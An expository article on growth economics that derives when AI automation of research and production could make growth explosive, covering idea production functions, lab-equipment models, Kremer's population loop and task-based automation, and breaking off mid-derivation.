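# Accumulable Research Inputs and the Threshold for Explosive Growth

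## Ideas, growth and inputs that grow with output

Growth economists attribute long-run increases in output per person mainly to technology, meaning the designs, methods and processes that let the same workers and machines produce more. New technology comes largely from research, which has so far needed people. Artificial intelligence may change that. If machines could do what researchers do, progress would presumably speed up, much as it would if the world trained more scientists. In many growth models, though, the growth rate would then keep rising instead of settling at a higher level.

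This does not require machines that are cleverer than people. If a laboratory replaces its 1,000 researchers with 1,000 equally able machines, nothing changes at first. Some years later, partly thanks to the laboratory's discoveries, the economy is twice as rich and can afford 2,000 machines. It could also afford 2,000 salaries, but the laboratory can hire people from other jobs only until the supply runs out, and richer populations do not have more children. Machine research can therefore pay for its own expansion in a way that human research currently cannot.

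### Why ideas give increasing returns

An idea differs from a machine in that any number of people can use it at once. Economists call this non-rivalry. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, illustrates it with a chip factory. To double its output of chips, a firm builds a second factory with the same equipment, materials and kinds of workers, but it does not have to invent the chip again. The idea is the chip's design. The firm may need another copy of the blueprint, but that copy is an ordinary good, like the equipment. Jones quotes Thomas Jefferson, who in 1813 compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another.

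Doubling every ordinary input doubles output if technology is unchanged. If technology doubles as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In the simplest case, output is Y = A × L, where A is technology and L is labour. Doubling L alone doubles output, and doubling both A and L quadruples it.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of tools per person, so one more inventor can make everybody richer. But increasing returns do not guarantee accelerating growth, because new ideas may become harder to find and some inputs may not grow with output.

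### The idea production function

Let R stand for research input, such as the number of researchers at work. The idea production function relates the speed of technological progress to research input and to the technology already in existence:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

The units make the constant of proportionality equal to 1. The exponent λ measures parallel returns. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress this year. People who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably below 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

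The exponent on A combines two opposite effects. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". But researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for later, an effect known as "fishing out". Jones writes the exponent as φ, which equals 1 − β. If β is 0, a fixed research staff improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as technology advances, and if β is above 1, even the absolute gain shrinks.

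Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

Suppose research input grows steadily at the rate g_R. The numerator then grows at λ × g_R and the denominator at β × g_A. For g_A to stay constant the two must match, so λ × g_R = β × g_A, and

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the long-run growth of technology per unit of growth in research input. When β is above 0, technology growth moves towards r × g_R. It slows when it is above that rate, because the denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and speeds up when it is below.

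Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, quote a figure of about one third for r from the empirical literature. With r = 0.32 and research input growing by 4% a year, technology grows in the long run by 0.32 × 4% = 1.28% a year. Research input doubles every 17 years and technology every 54. Each time technology doubles, research input must therefore be nearly nine times as large as before to keep technology's percentage growth rate constant.

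Two variations on this example, both with λ = 1 and so β ≈ 3.1, show how a human research workforce limits growth. If the number of researchers stops growing, the 1.28% growth rate halves within 25 years and keeps falling. If the number instead jumps tenfold overnight and then resumes its 4% growth, technology at first advances by 12.8% a year, but the rate falls back towards 1.28%. The level of technology ends up about 2.1 times (10^0.32) what it would otherwise have been. So even a very large one-off increase in research, whoever or whatever does the work, raises growth only temporarily, though it permanently raises the level of technology.

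### Inputs that output can buy

A lasting change in growth requires research input that keeps responding to output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Formally, the input's rate of increase must rise with output. The standard example is capital, meaning machines and buildings. Its equation is dK/dt = sY − δK, where s is the share of output (Y) that people save and invest and δ is the rate at which capital (K) wears out. Computing hardware fits the same equation. Land is not accumulable, and neither is human labour in a modern economy. Technology is accumulable indirectly, if higher output leads to more research.

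Reinvesting output in capital is too weak a feedback loop to sustain growth by itself. With a capital share of 0.4, doubling the stock of machines while labour and technology stay fixed raises output by only 32%, and the next doubling of machines has to come out of that smaller gain. Davidson gives the example of laptops, since after a certain number there is nobody left to use another one. Growth can accelerate when labour, or something that does the work of labour, can be accumulated along with capital and technology. Doubling all three then more than doubles output, and growth speeds up unless the returns to research diminish very steeply.

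### When population was accumulable

For most of history, human labour was accumulable because more food supported more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models this with output that depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If m is land's share of output, income per person is A × P^(−m), which rises with technology and falls with population. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income exceeds subsistence and shrinks when it falls below. Income then stays at subsistence, so P^m must rise in step with A, and population grows 1/m times as fast as technology. If land's share is one third, which Kremer considers generous, each 1% improvement in technology brings 3% more people.

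In the other half of the loop, people produce ideas. In Kremer's simplest version, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a constant percentage (λ = 1 and β = 0). Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, and so does population. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which would stay constant under ordinary exponential growth.

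Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population over a million years. Some of these estimates follow, with each growth rate averaged over the period up to the next date in Kremer's series.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
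| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The population growth rate clearly rose as population grew, but not always in proportion. Between 1500 and 1960, population multiplied by seven and its growth rate by eight, which is close to proportional. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, however, population multiplied by 34 while its growth rate less than doubled, though the ancient figures are very uncertain. A second test avoids some of these difficulties by comparing regions that had no contact with one another after the last ice age. Davidson reports that the ranking of Kremer's five regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led for another reason, such as its better supply of plants and animals to domesticate.

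If ideas get harder to find, the feedback loop weakens but growth does not necessarily stop accelerating. Because A rises in proportion to P^m, the idea production function makes the growth rate of technology proportional to P^(λ − mβ). Growth accelerates as long as that exponent is positive, which means r must exceed land's share. In Kremer's case of λ = 1 and β = 1, the growth rate of population rises with the two-thirds power of population, or with the 0.9 power if capital enters production and land's share is only a tenth. At r = 0.32, the outcome would depend on which land share is right, and a modern estimate of r may be a poor guide to the ancient world.

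According to Davidson, falling birth rates broke the loop. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to faster population growth. Growth in output per person at the technological frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards and has stayed near 2% a year since 1900. This pattern fits the idea production function, in which steady growth in the number of researchers produces steady growth in technology once population no longer responds to output. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to exponential population growth being the ultimate explanation for the steady growth in incomes.

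Two rival explanations deserve some weight. Most work on very long-run growth emphasises a single structural change around the industrial revolution and gives the smooth population loop a smaller role. In support of this view, David Roodman's increasing-returns model underpredicted how fast growth rose in that period. Ideas may also have become much harder to find in the twentieth century, and this may have done more than falling birth rates to end the acceleration. Using several growth models, Davidson found that if more output had kept leading to more people, economic growth would have continued to accelerate despite the diminishing returns to research that economists have measured. This result depends on the models being roughly right, but it makes falling birth rates the likelier cause.

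AI labour would restore the feedback loop. Davidson imagines robots that can do any human task at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and an economy can invest output in more robots, just as it invests in more lorries or lathes. More ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI workers, and more AI workers to more ideas. Davidson gave this scenario a better than one-in-three chance of producing explosive growth, which the 2021 report defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, regardless of how it grows afterwards.

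Automating research would not produce explosive growth unless the number of automated researchers also grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this point about research on AI itself, where efficiency improvements take the place of population growth by letting the same hardware run more automated researchers. Without such improvements or more hardware, the population of automated researchers is constant and, like a constant human population, cannot sustain even exponential growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider this technological feedback together with the economic one, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two feedbacks together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

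### Four shapes of growth

The effect of closing the loop shows up in one exponent. Suppose that research input rises with technology as A^k, where k is larger the more strongly progress feeds back into research. Replacing R with A^k in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = A^(1+x), with x = kλ − β

The sign of x determines the shape of growth. With a constant human population, k is zero, so x equals −β and is negative. Machines that can be bought with output make k positive, and x may then reach or exceed zero.

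To see how, start technology at the level A₀ and call its initial growth rate g₀, which equals A₀^x. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^(1+x) and integrating over time gives

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − x g₀ t)^(−1/x)

and a growth rate at time t of g₀ / (1 − x g₀ t). If x is negative, the denominator increases for ever and growth slows towards zero. At x = 0 the growth rate stays at g₀, which is exponential growth. If x is positive the denominator shrinks, and it reaches zero at the date

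t* = 1 / (x g₀)

For example, if technology initially grows at 2% a year and x is 0.5, then t* is 1 / (0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The growth rate is 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75, 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. Technology is four times its starting level after 50 years and 100 times after 90, whereas steady 2% growth would have multiplied it by six in those 90 years. It passes every finite level before year 100. Trammell and Korinek give the intuition with x = 1, where each doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes half a year and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. A real economy would depart from the equation before technology became infinite.

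Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that powers of A leave out a fourth possibility. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit but slowly enough that technology is finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

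| Shape | Equation | Growth rate | Path of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | dA/dt = A^(1+x), x below 0 | Falls towards zero | A power of time |
| Exponential | dA/dt = A | Constant | A₀ × e^t |
| Faster than exponential, finite at every date | dA/dt = A log A | Rises without limit | A₀^(e^t) |
| Finite-time | dA/dt = A^(1+x), x above 0 | Rises without limit before t* | Proportional to 1/(t* − t)^(1/x) |

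*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, has names for the last two rows. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates increase without bound but are finite at any moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy that has automated the production of all goods while technology continues to improve at a constant rate g. Output is then Y = A × K and, ignoring wear and tear, grows at the rate g + sA. If g is 2% and sA starts at 5%, output grows by 7% a year at first. Technology doubles every 35 years, so output growth rises to 12% after 35 years and 22% after 70. Their simplest Type II case is the equation dA/dt = A^(1+x) with x above 0, which can arise when machines take over the production of ideas.

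The two types would be difficult to tell apart from data. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, even though the first three figures look like the approach to a blow-up date.

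## Research bought with output: the lab-equipment model

How strongly technological progress feeds back into research depends on which inputs research uses. If research used only people's time, a rich economy could do no more of it than a poor one with the same population. But research also uses computers, microscopes and chemicals, and an economy can buy more of these as it grows, even before machines replace any researchers.

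### Where the model comes from

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, asked whether trade between similar rich countries raises growth permanently. They modelled research in two ways. In the "knowledge-driven" version, from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change*, skilled people use existing knowledge to produce new designs, and equipment is of no use. In the "lab equipment" version, research uses skilled labour, unskilled labour and capital goods in the same proportions as manufacturing, so giving up one unit of goods always frees enough inputs to produce the same number of designs. Free trade in goods, without any exchange of ideas, raises long-run growth only in the lab-equipment version.

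Economists usually summarise the lab-equipment model by saying that output buys research. Groth (2015) admits in *The lab-equipment model* that this looks peculiar at first, because laboratories seem to turn goods into inventions without researchers. The statement is shorthand for a more detailed model in which every sector employs labour and all sectors combine their inputs in the same way, so a research budget pays for wages as well as instruments.

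Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year when the capital share α is 0.4. About $4 million pays for the use of buildings and equipment and $6 million for wages. If the economy doubles in size while its population stays the same, the laboratory's budget doubles too. It employs the same number of people at twice the pay and has twice the equipment. In the model, this counts as twice as much research input, although doubling the equipment alone would raise research input by only 32%. The rest comes from better technology, which by assumption makes researchers more productive, just as it does factory workers. This assumption is strong because where research depends mainly on researchers' time, a larger budget may do little more than raise their salaries.

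### Deriving the threshold

Let research receive a fixed share v of output, and let technology, capital and labour produce goods:

R = vY

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Because v is fixed, research input grows at the same rate as output. In the long run technology grows r times as fast as research input, so

g_A = r × g_Y

The growth rate of output is the sum of the contributions of technology, capital and labour:

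g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1 − α) g_L

People invest a constant share of output, so capital can grow at a constant rate only if it keeps pace with output. Setting g_K equal to g_Y and rearranging gives

g_Y = g_A / (1 − α) + g_L

The division by 1 − α reflects the extra capital that better technology brings. A 1% improvement in technology first raises output by 1%. Capital then rises by 1%, which adds another 0.4% to output, and so on until output is up by about 1.67%.

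Substituting for g_A closes the loop:

g_Y = [r / (1 − α)] × g_Y + g_L

The term in square brackets is the loop gain. If output growth rises by one percentage point, research grows one point faster, technology r points faster, and output r/(1 − α) points faster as a result. When the gain is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth settles down. When it is above 1, each round adds more, and no constant growth rate can satisfy the equation in a growing population. The threshold is therefore

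r > 1 − α

Above the threshold, growth accelerates even if the population is constant. If capital keeps pace with output, then output and research input are both proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+x), where x = λ/(1 − α) − β. The exponent x is positive exactly when r exceeds 1 − α, and output then goes to infinity in finite time. Capital actually falls behind when output accelerates, because people built it up from earlier, smaller incomes. This slows growth but doesn't change the threshold. Trammell and Korinek prove this for a similar model in which research uses a fixed share of the capital stock. With a constant population, output in their model goes to infinity in finite time above the threshold, grows exponentially exactly at it, and grows only as a power of time below it.

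### Growth below the threshold

With r = 0.32 and α = 0.4, the gain is 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53. Some feedback exists, but it cannot sustain itself. Solving the last equation for output growth gives

g_Y = g_L / (1 − gain) = g_L / 0.47 ≈ 2.1 × g_L

If the population grows by 1% a year, output eventually grows by 2.1% and output per person by 1.1%. Without technological progress, output would grow by 1%. The first trip round the loop adds 0.53 percentage points, the second 0.28 and the third 0.15, and with all later trips included, growth reaches 2.1%. If research used only people's time, only the first addition would occur and output would grow by 1.5%. Lab equipment therefore noticeably raises long-run growth but doesn't make it accelerate. The loop multiplies population growth, so if the population stops growing, output growth fades.

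The multiplier rises steeply near the threshold. At the same r, a capital share of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 2.8, a share of 0.6 gives 5, and a share of 0.65 gives nearly 12. Growth could become much faster well before it became explosive, for example if automation raised the capital share. But these are long-run rates, and the economy approaches them very slowly. In the example with 1% population growth, if λ is 1 and capital wears out at 5% a year, an economy that starts near its long-run growth rate takes about 80 years to close half the remaining gap.

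### More than one accumulable input

The condition r > 1 − α treats capital as the only input to goods production that people can build up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, allow any number of such inputs, including AI workers. Let d stand for their combined returns, so that doubling all of them, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^d. The condition then becomes

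r + d > 1

When capital is the only accumulable input, d equals α and the two conditions are the same. In general the gain is r/(1 − d), so with r = 0.32, growth explodes if d is above 0.68.

Their derivation does not assume a balanced path. A fixed share of output goes to research and another fixed share to the accumulable inputs, whose proportions to one another never change. Output growth then has two parts, one from technology and one from accumulation:

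g_Y = c₁ A^(−β) Y^λ + c₂ A^(1/d) Y^(1−1/d)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. At a given level of output, a higher A makes the technology term smaller, because ideas are harder to find. It makes the accumulation term larger, because an economy with better technology produces the same output from fewer machines, and the same investment therefore expands its stock of machines by a larger percentage. The two terms cannot both be small. Erdil and Besiroglu use the fact that a weighted average is at least as large as the corresponding geometric mean, and choose the weights so that A cancels out. What is left is a minimum growth rate that depends only on output:

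g_Y ≥ c × Y^e, with e = (r + d − 1) / (d + 1/β)

When r + d exceeds 1, e is positive. The growth rate then rises with output at least this fast, so output becomes infinite in finite time.

The derivation assumes constant investment shares for simplicity, though people need not choose them in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this hardly matters, because if some saving rule can produce explosive growth, an economy without severe market failures can achieve it too. Even if explosive growth is possible, people might prefer to consume more and invest less. The derivation also omits depreciation, which would slow growth but not move the threshold, as the balanced-growth derivation with depreciation shows.

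A more important assumption is that technology multiplies the output of all other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu also tried a more general production function, which allows for the possibility that ideas and machines are useful only in fixed proportions. With this function and constant returns to the other inputs, they could guarantee explosive growth only if r exceeded one half, and 0.32 is below that.

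### When capital alone produces goods

If machines could do all the work and nothing else were scarce, doubling the machines would double output, so d would equal 1. Output would then be A × K, and accumulation alone would sustain exponential growth even if technology did not improve. The gain r/(1 − d) would have no finite value, and any positive r would make growth explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast that exponential growth might be. They assumed the human brain performs about 10^15 computing operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, equipment with that capacity cost about $15,000, including electricity. If an AI system on such equipment could replace an average American worker, and people saved 20% of output, the economy would grow by about 30% a year with no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Davidson, call growth above that rate "explosive".

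The figure would fall to about 6% a year if matching a worker took ten times as much computing. It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and if the equipment wore out at 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output to reach the original figure. Falling hardware prices would raise growth. Delays in investment matter less than one might expect. If they average a little over three years, they reduce growth from a potential 30% a year to about 19%. They would matter more in an accelerating economy, because once potential growth is very fast, actual growth in this model rises only with the square root of potential growth.

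Adding technological progress at r = 0.32 turns this exponential growth into growth that reaches infinite output in finite time, although it accelerates gradually at first. With λ = 1, the exponent e is about 0.24, so output has to rise 17-fold for its growth rate to double. On the model's long-run path, an economy growing by 3% a year would reach infinite output in nearly 140 years, and one growing by 30% a year would do so in about 14.

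### Land and other fixed inputs

Even an economy with unlimited machine labour would need space, energy and minerals. If inputs that people cannot accumulate receive a share m of output, then d = 1 − m and the condition becomes r > m. Kremer's model gives the same condition for the pre-industrial world, where population could grow but land was fixed.

| Inputs that cannot grow with output | Their share of output | d | Gain at r = 0.32 | Long-run result |
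|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 60% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.1 times population growth |
| Land and resources | 33% | 0.67 | 0.96 | Growth slowly fades |
| Land and resources | 20% | 0.80 | 1.6 | Finite-time growth |
| Land and resources | 10% | 0.90 | 3.2 | Finite-time growth |
| None | 0% | 1 | No finite value | Finite-time growth |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.68 a low threshold and cite estimates of returns to scale in existing economies that are well above it. Those estimates are only partly relevant because they mostly describe firms and industries, which can expand by outbidding others for land, whereas the world as a whole cannot.

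The figures in the table also depend on land's share staying the same however many machines the economy has. If machines are a poor substitute for land, land's share will rise as machines multiply, d will fall, and a gain that starts above 1 may drop below it. Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which machines that replace labour perfectly do not raise long-run growth.

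Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource will eventually stop growth, and ask how much output could grow before then. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the energy that arrives from the sun. On these figures, output could grow roughly a hundredfold even with no improvement in resource efficiency, which is about 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that fixed inputs would prevent growth that fast at between 10% and 33%. Physical limits probably do allow as much growth as they suggest, but land could become expensive and take a larger share of output long before the economy had built on all of it.

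### Results that rest on an exact value

Romer's knowledge-driven model assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. This means β is 0, so the returns to research, λ/β, are infinite, and growth is steady only if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones points out that if their number grows, the growth rate grows exponentially. With λ = 1 and 1% more researchers each year, technology growth of 2% a year rises to 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140. If output buys the research instead, the gain is infinite and growth becomes infinite in finite time, whatever the capital share. Jones rejects β = 0 partly because US growth was fairly stable through the twentieth century, even though the economy and its research effort became much larger.

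The original lab-equipment model has constant growth for a different reason. Rivera-Batiz and Romer measure technology by the number of designs for capital goods, and a given amount of research always adds the same number of designs. If research grows by 1% a year, the number of designs also grows by 1% a year in the long run. Their production function implies that each 1% increase in designs raises productivity by 1 − α percent, so r is 1 − α and the gain is exactly 1. They also have to hold the workforce constant to keep growth steady.

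Economists call such assumptions "knife-edge" conditions because growth stays constant only if x is exactly 0. Robert Solow criticized the new growth models for this in 1994. Jones accepts the criticism but adds that every theory of steady growth needs such a condition somewhere. Jones would put it in population growth, since twice as many people with the same family sizes have twice as many children. There is no comparable reason for β to be exactly 0, or for the gain to be exactly 1.

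The effect of a small departure from the threshold depends on the time available. Suppose technology initially grows by 2% a year and x is 0.05 instead of 0. Output becomes infinite after 1,000 years, but growth a century from now would be only 2.2%, so an economy barely above the threshold would be hard to distinguish from one barely below it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) extends the knife-edge criticism to Erdil and Besiroglu, calling their result a trivial consequence of such assumptions. This is unfair because r + d > 1 is an inequality, and at r = 0.32 any d above 0.68 satisfies it. The essay also objects that ideas are getting harder to find, but a positive β already allows for that.

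The essay's doubts about r are more serious. It predicts that r will fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also argues that increasing returns in one line of business may not carry over to the whole economy, since a better way to make pizza does little for hamburgers. An economy-wide estimate of r should already reflect past effects of this sort, though research could become more thinly spread in future. How far r could fall before growth stopped accelerating depends on the share of output that goes to fixed inputs. If that share is 10%, r could fall from 0.32 to just above 0.1 and growth would still accelerate, but if it is 30%, almost any decline in r would stop the acceleration.

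## Replacing researchers with machines: deriving the threshold

In the lab-equipment model, laboratories and factories use people and machines in the same proportions. But machines might take over most research while people still build houses and look after children, or the other way round. Finding the threshold in such cases requires a model in which machines take over work piece by piece and at different speeds in research and goods production.

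### A model built from tasks

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, provided the basis for one while studying why productivity differs so much between countries. Innovations in that paper save labour but require more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. Aghion and colleagues use a simple form of the model, in which output is the product of many tasks:

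Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

Each X is the amount of one task, and the exponents add up to 1. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once a task can be automated, one unit of capital can also produce one unit of it. Because the task amounts are multiplied together with fixed exponents, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. When machines make one task more plentiful, its price falls just enough to keep its share of total spending the same.

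Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, each with an exponent of 0.1. Machines do four of them and people do six, so the capital share α is 0.4. The economy has 400 machines and 60 workers, which puts 100 machines on each machine task and 10 workers on each human task. With A equal to 1, output is 100^0.4 × 10^0.6, or about 25.

Now suppose machines become able to do three of the six human tasks. The economy spreads its machines over seven tasks, with 57 on each, and concentrates its workers on three, with 20 on each. Output rises to about 42. This is a one-off gain, but the economy also responds differently to investment from then on. Doubling the number of machines used to raise output by 32%, and now raises it by 62%, because capital's exponent has gone from 0.4 to 0.7. In general, automating a share f of labour's tasks raises the exponent from α to

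α + f(1 − α)

Here f is 0.5, and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Labour's remaining exponent is (1 − f)(1 − α) = 0.3. If the tasks differ in importance, f measures their share of the wage bill rather than their number.

The formula assumes that firms want to use machines wherever they can. Trammell and Korinek's condition for this is that each machine task has at least as many machines as each human task has workers. The example meets this condition, with 57 machines on each machine task and 20 workers on each human task. If machines could do nine tasks, there would be only 44 machines on each, and 60 workers on the remaining task. The economy would then do better if some workers moved back to tasks that machines can do, and the exponent of 0.9 would not apply until there were more machines.

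Automation in this model raises growth even if nothing feeds back into research. Long-run growth in output per person equals the rate of technological improvement divided by labour's exponent, so with technology improving by 1.2% a year, it would rise from 2% to 4% in the example. Aghion and colleagues point out that this fits the historical record badly. Automation has continued since the industrial revolution, so growth and the capital share should both have kept rising, but in the United States they were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Perhaps people invented new tasks for themselves as fast as machines took over old ones, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have proposed. Or the elasticity may be below 1, so that tasks that still need people take a growing share of spending. The model assumes an elasticity of 1 for convenience, which makes explosive growth easier to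 reach than a lower one would.

### Automating all of one sector

In Example 1 of Aghion and colleagues, machines do every task in goods production and technology improves at a constant rate, which produces a Type I explosion. Philip Trammell, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, a publisher of open research evaluations, noted that the explosion does not require a constant rate of improvement. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology would improve by an ever smaller percentage each year, but both technology and the growth rate of output would still eventually exceed any level.

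Growth could take a very long time to accelerate, because the economy's extra output does not fund any extra research. Suppose r is 0.32, λ is 1, technology at first grows by 1.28% a year, and the accumulation of machines adds another 5 percentage points to output growth. With a constant number of researchers, the machines' contribution would take about 190 years to reach 10 points.

Example 2 reverses the roles, so people make all the goods (Y = A × L) and machines do all the research. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and the stock of machines eventually does too. This increases research input by 1%, which raises technology by a further r percent. The gain is therefore r, and growth becomes infinite in finite time if r is above 1. Aghion and colleagues state this condition for λ = 1, where it becomes β < 1.

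Their proof for this case is short. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rates of technology and capital are

g_A = K / A^β and g_K = sL × A / K

Multiplying the growth rates of technology and capital cancels K and leaves sL × A^(1−β). Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so the square of g_A exceeds this product, and g_A rises at least in proportion to A^((1−β)/2). When β is below 1, this is a positive power of A, so technology becomes infinite in finite time.

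At r of about one third, the gain falls far short of 1, and automating research alone would not keep growth accelerating. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. It could still provide a large temporary boost. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary boost could have permanent effects if it sped up the development of machines that can also produce goods.

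Machine researchers might also face a different β from human ones. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because scientists have more to learn before they can contribute anything new, and a machine that can absorb far more of the literature would suffer less from this. But if the easy discoveries are gone, machines would have the same problem, as Aghion and colleagues point out.

### Automating part of both

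In Example 3, people continue to do some of the work in both sectors. Let q be capital's share in research, meaning the share of research tasks that machines do, including those that laboratory equipment does already. Let ℓ be labour's remaining share in goods production, (1 − f_Y)(1 − α). With L workers making goods and S researchers, both constant in number, the model is

Y = A × K^(1−ℓ) × L^ℓ

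R = K^q × S^(1−q)

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

The loop now has three steps. A 1% improvement in technology raises output and capital by 1/ℓ percent, once capital has caught up. Research input rises by q/ℓ percent, because only the machine part of research grows. Technology then rises by r times that amount. So

gain = r × q / ℓ

or, in words, the returns to research, times capital's share in research, divided by labour's remaining share in goods. If the gain is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time, although people still do part of the work in both sectors.

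Suppose machines do half of all research in the ten-task economy. Before machines can do the three extra goods tasks, ℓ is 0.6 and growth explodes only if r is above 1.2. Afterwards, ℓ is 0.3 and any r above 0.6 is enough. Automating half of labour's tasks in goods production therefore raises the gain as much as doubling capital's share in research would.

Lowering ℓ can ultimately raise the gain more than raising q can, because q cannot exceed 1 but ℓ can fall to 0. As ℓ approaches 0, the gain rises without limit, so complete automation of both sectors leads to finite-time growth however steeply ideas get harder to find. Trammell's review of Aghion and colleagues argues that this could have been their main result, though they never quite state it. The result holds only if goods production needs no land or other fixed input. The share of any such input would be added to labour's share in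 the denominator, which would limit the gain.

| Who does the work | q | ℓ | Gain | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all research | 0 | 1 − α | 0 | Slows towards zero |
| Machines make all goods, people do all research (Example 1) | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Rises without limit, finite at every date |
| Machines do all research, people make all goods (Example 2) | 1 | 1 | r | Finite-time if r is above 1 |
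| People and machines share both (Example 3) | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | rq/ℓ | Finite-time if r is above ℓ/q |
| Machines do everything | 1 | 0 | No finite value | Finite-time at any positive r |

These formulas assume that a 1% rise in A raises output by 1% when capital and labour are unchanged. Aghion and colleagues allow a general exponent σ, so that goods production uses A^σ. The first step of the loop is then σ times as strong, and the gain becomes σ × r × q / ℓ. They illustrate it by setting three parameters to one half: capital's exponent in goods, capital's exponent in the idea production function, and φ. In the notation used here, ℓ, λq and β are all 0.5. The gain is

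σ × (0.5 / 0.5) / 0.5 = 2σ

and growth becomes infinite in finite time if σ is above one half.

The exponent σ depends on the units used to measure technology. If economists measure technology by its effect on productivity, they are measuring A^σ, which enters goods production with an exponent of 1 and has returns to research of σ × r. A separate σ is needed only when A measures something else, such as the number of designs or the speed of a computer chip. The illustration's parameters are generous, since with λ and σ both equal to 1 they imply an r of 2, about six times the estimate of 0.32.

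### Proving it

Following the loop step by step shows where the threshold should be. But capital falls behind when growth accelerates, so a proof has to track capital and technology separately.

The method from Example 2 does not carry over easily. Multiplying the two growth rates now gives, apart from a constant,

g_A × g_K = A^(1−β) × K^(λq−ℓ)

and K no longer cancels. The published proof tried to get rid of it through a chain of inequalities, but the last step was wrong. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and Jones credits Trammell for both in a corrected copy of the chapter. The condition itself was right all along.

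Trammell and Korinek deal with K in an appendix. Above the threshold, the growth rates of capital and technology both eventually rise. This requires g_A to lie between ℓ × g_K and (λq/β) × g_K, which keeps K between two powers of A. The proof uses the lower limit on K if the exponent λq − ℓ is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. Either way, the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as some positive power of A.

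Jones suspected that there was a neater way and used the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one, which Jones published the following month. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes the prompt, which already stated the condition, so the model contributed the proof and not the threshold. The answer also used the term "loop gain" for the product that must exceed 1.

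The proof starts from the equations for capital and technology. Choosing units so that the constant numbers of workers and researchers drop out, these are

dK/dt = s A K^(1−ℓ) − δK

dA/dt = K^(λq) A^(1−β)

Each variable appears as a power in its own equation, which makes the pair awkward to solve. The key step is to replace K and A with

k = K^ℓ and a = A^β

If no further goods tasks have been automated, ℓ is 1 − α and k is K^(1−α). The chain rule gives dk/dt = ℓ K^(ℓ−1) × dK/dt, and the factor K^(ℓ−1) cancels the K^(1−ℓ) in the investment term. The same thing happens to A in the other equation. Without depreciation, the system reduces to

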